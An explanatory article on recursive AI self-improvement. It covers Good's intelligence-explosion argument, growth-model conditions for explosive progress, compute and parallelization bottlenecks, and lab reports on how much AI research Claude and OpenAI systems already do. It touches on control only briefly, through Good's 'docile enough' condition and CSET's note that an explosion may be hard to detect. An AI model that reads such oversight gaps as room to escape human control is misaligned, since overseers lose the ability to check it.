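Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people have still done most of the designing. Machine researchers could do the designing themselves, so each improvement in AI would add to the research effort behind the next one. Researchers who model this loop can get anything from a temporary speed-up to explosive growth within a few years, depending on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

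### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The passage, which the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, includes a condition that people often omit, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

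Good thought that people would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the more important problem is that he gave no reason why the gains would come faster and faster, as an explosion requires. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better. Suppose the first improvement is 10 percent, the next is 5 percent, and each later one is half the size of the one before. The machines never stop improving, but they never get more than about 21 percent better than the first.

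### The condition for explosive growth

The idea production function shows when the gains would speed up. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many machine researchers. If machines do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research effort rises in proportion to A, so S = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into dA/dt = a S^λ A^φ and dividing by A gives

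growth rate of A = a c^λ A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If the sum is 1, growth is steady. If it is less than 1, growth slows, even though the number of machine researchers keeps rising.

The table compares two cases with λ at 0.75. In both, software takes a year to double in efficiency at first.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time needed if φ = 0.5 | Time needed if φ = 0 |
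|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10 months | 14 months |
| 5th | 6 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| First ten together | 5 years | 25 years |

When φ is 0.5, infinitely many more doublings would occur within 13 months of the tenth. Economists call the point at which efficiency becomes infinite a singularity, but real software would reach some physical limit first. When φ is 0, there is no explosion, but the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 25 years.

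When φ is below 1, the condition is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times a technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. The American economy's ratio is about 0.32, far below 1, but AI software and computer chips have improved much faster for the research effort put into them.

### Linked research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help one another, including research on software, hardware and technology in general. In what the paper calls the technological feedback loop, better software and better chips both let people run more machine researchers, which can then improve either. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research.

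Two sectors can together produce explosive growth even if neither would alone. Suppose the return to research is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware, and that machines do all the research in both. Doubling the research effort eventually gives 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of hardware efficiency. The number of machine researchers depends on both, so it rises by 1.1 doublings, which is more than the initial doubling, and growth is explosive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain the general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Davidson and colleagues put the effects of every sector on every other into a matrix, and growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is greater than 1.

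The economic loop adds to the total but takes longer, because companies have to build data centres and power stations. Politics can also interrupt it. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years.

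Automating even 5 percent of chip research could matter because its return has been unusually high. In the Moore's law data, each doubling of research effort has come with about 5.5 doublings in the number of transistors. If the tasks in chip research combine as a geometric average, automating 5 percent of them adds 0.05 × 5.5, or about 0.28, to the total return. With a return of 0.8, acceleration from software research alone would fade out, but the contribution from chips would raise the total to 1.08, above the threshold of 1. These figures are illustrative, and new chips also take time to manufacture.

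If research has the kind of bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones thinks likely, such as θ = −1, even perfect machines could speed up chip research by at most 11 percent by doing tasks that took 5 percent of spending. There is no such limit if tasks combine as a geometric average, but a million times as many machine researchers on those tasks would only double the effective research effort.

Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This is consistent with Jones's formula, which sets no limit on the speed-up once people keep no tasks. But Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts with software research already fully automated. If people kept tasks that took 5 percent of spending on that research, Jones's formula would limit the speed-up to 400 times, which would be spectacular but not a singularity. The six-year result is therefore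 an estimate of what could happen after full automation, and provides little evidence about how soon that will come.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI is already speeding up its own progress. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can speed up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or the computing power used to train models. They measure AI's abilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

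By one estimate, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes about a third as much computing as it did the year before. The number of staff and chips used in research has also roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. At that return, researchers need about 15 percent more effort to keep up the same pace after algorithms become 15 percent more efficient, a gain that adds about one point to a model's ECI score. An acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if each extra ECI point increases research effort by more than about 15 percent.

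To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think this is an overestimate, and they note that human work is only one input to research. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

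This conclusion depends on very uncertain numbers. Another estimate they cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. But the gain could be smaller. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point.

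The 9 percent is also an average, and recent models may have helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 percent. One sign that AI is becoming more useful in research is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the models' work, but not how much faster its research is going.

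Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced the computing needed for that step to zero, the total would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Forecasts vary as well. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, measured by the combined growth of computing and algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be reasonable, because a system that can build its successor might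 not build it faster than people and machines working together.

### Is computing power for experiments a bottleneck?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for training the final versions of its models and the rest for experiments and other preparatory work. If a laboratory gets a million machine researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

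How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Staff have accounted for about a third of the cost of developing leading models, according to another estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If machines did all the staff's work instantly and for free, the speed-up under Jones's formula would be at most 2.25 times at θ = −1 and would have no limit at θ = 0.

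Better algorithms could also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a more efficient training method lets them run more tests on the same chips, so computing limits research less as the software improves. But some ideas might work only at large scale, and each useful test of them would need about as much computing as training the latest models. The number of tests would then depend mainly on the number of chips, and clever researchers could help only by choosing the tests more carefully.

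In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing with researchers by looking at how the companies responded to changes in the relative cost of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress has improved the efficiency of the first stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. This suggests that some new algorithms are of little use without more computing power.

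Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power. If T is 4, raising A from 2 to 4 doubles capability from 8 to 16, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds nothing. Under this formula, a large group of machine researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon stop making progress. However, people may have invented algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more and more chips. With a fixed supply, researchers might look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many they would find.

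A laboratory could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen teams different numbers of AI agents and different amounts of computing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be guesses, but these managers weigh staff against computing every week.

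### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough chips, the work would still have to be divided up. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual models get this wrong because they allow for some duplication but assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In these models, with λ at 0.75, a million times as many researchers would work about 32,000 times as fast and finish a year's research in 17 minutes. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over.

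He argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can work together usefully. Better methods of dividing and combining work can raise it, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens after people automate research then depends on how quickly this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of machine researchers, the usual models are right.
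- If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology itself improves, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may give a higher growth rate that doesn't keep rising.

Adding chips would not let a laboratory run every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion parameters has far too many possible settings for anyone to store, let alone test. Training also has steps that must happen in sequence, so more chips allow more training runs in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run.

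Trammell expects machine researchers to coordinate more easily than people, which would allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But he thinks their similar biases severely limit them at present, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to forecasts of its timing, because hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

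### What the laboratories report

Public benchmarks show that AI can do more and more of the tasks in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But reproducing research is easier than doing original research, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on new questions did not satisfy the original researchers. Anthropic also accepts that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies.

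The main measure in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

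Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

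Claude could also lead a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If the tasks it leads would otherwise take 26 percent of spending, making them instant and free would make research at most 1.8 times as fast at θ = −1. The other tasks may already be causing delays, as The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month as the index, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Jones's model would predict a rapid rise in automation and a much smaller change in pace at this stage.

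OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, so the "intern" is far from the full automation that Davidson and colleagues assume in their simulation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

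Outsiders have begun to check such claims, but they can't publish everything they find. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because, Anthropic said, it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

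Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for research. Such data would help to show how strong the loop is. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It adds that almost all the evidence is what companies choose to release.

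### Faster AI research and progress in other fields

AI could improve very quickly at AI research without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI needs only the narrow abilities to keep improving its own algorithms, and a program can check whether a new algorithm trains a model with less compute.

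Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to accelerate first in narrow abilities. The acceleration might extend to mathematics, software and some computational chemistry while messier fields change slowly.

But narrow progress could turn into broad progress. An AI system used only to improve a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. A model with those abilities would need less data to be useful in biology, and could get better at laboratory work with practice.
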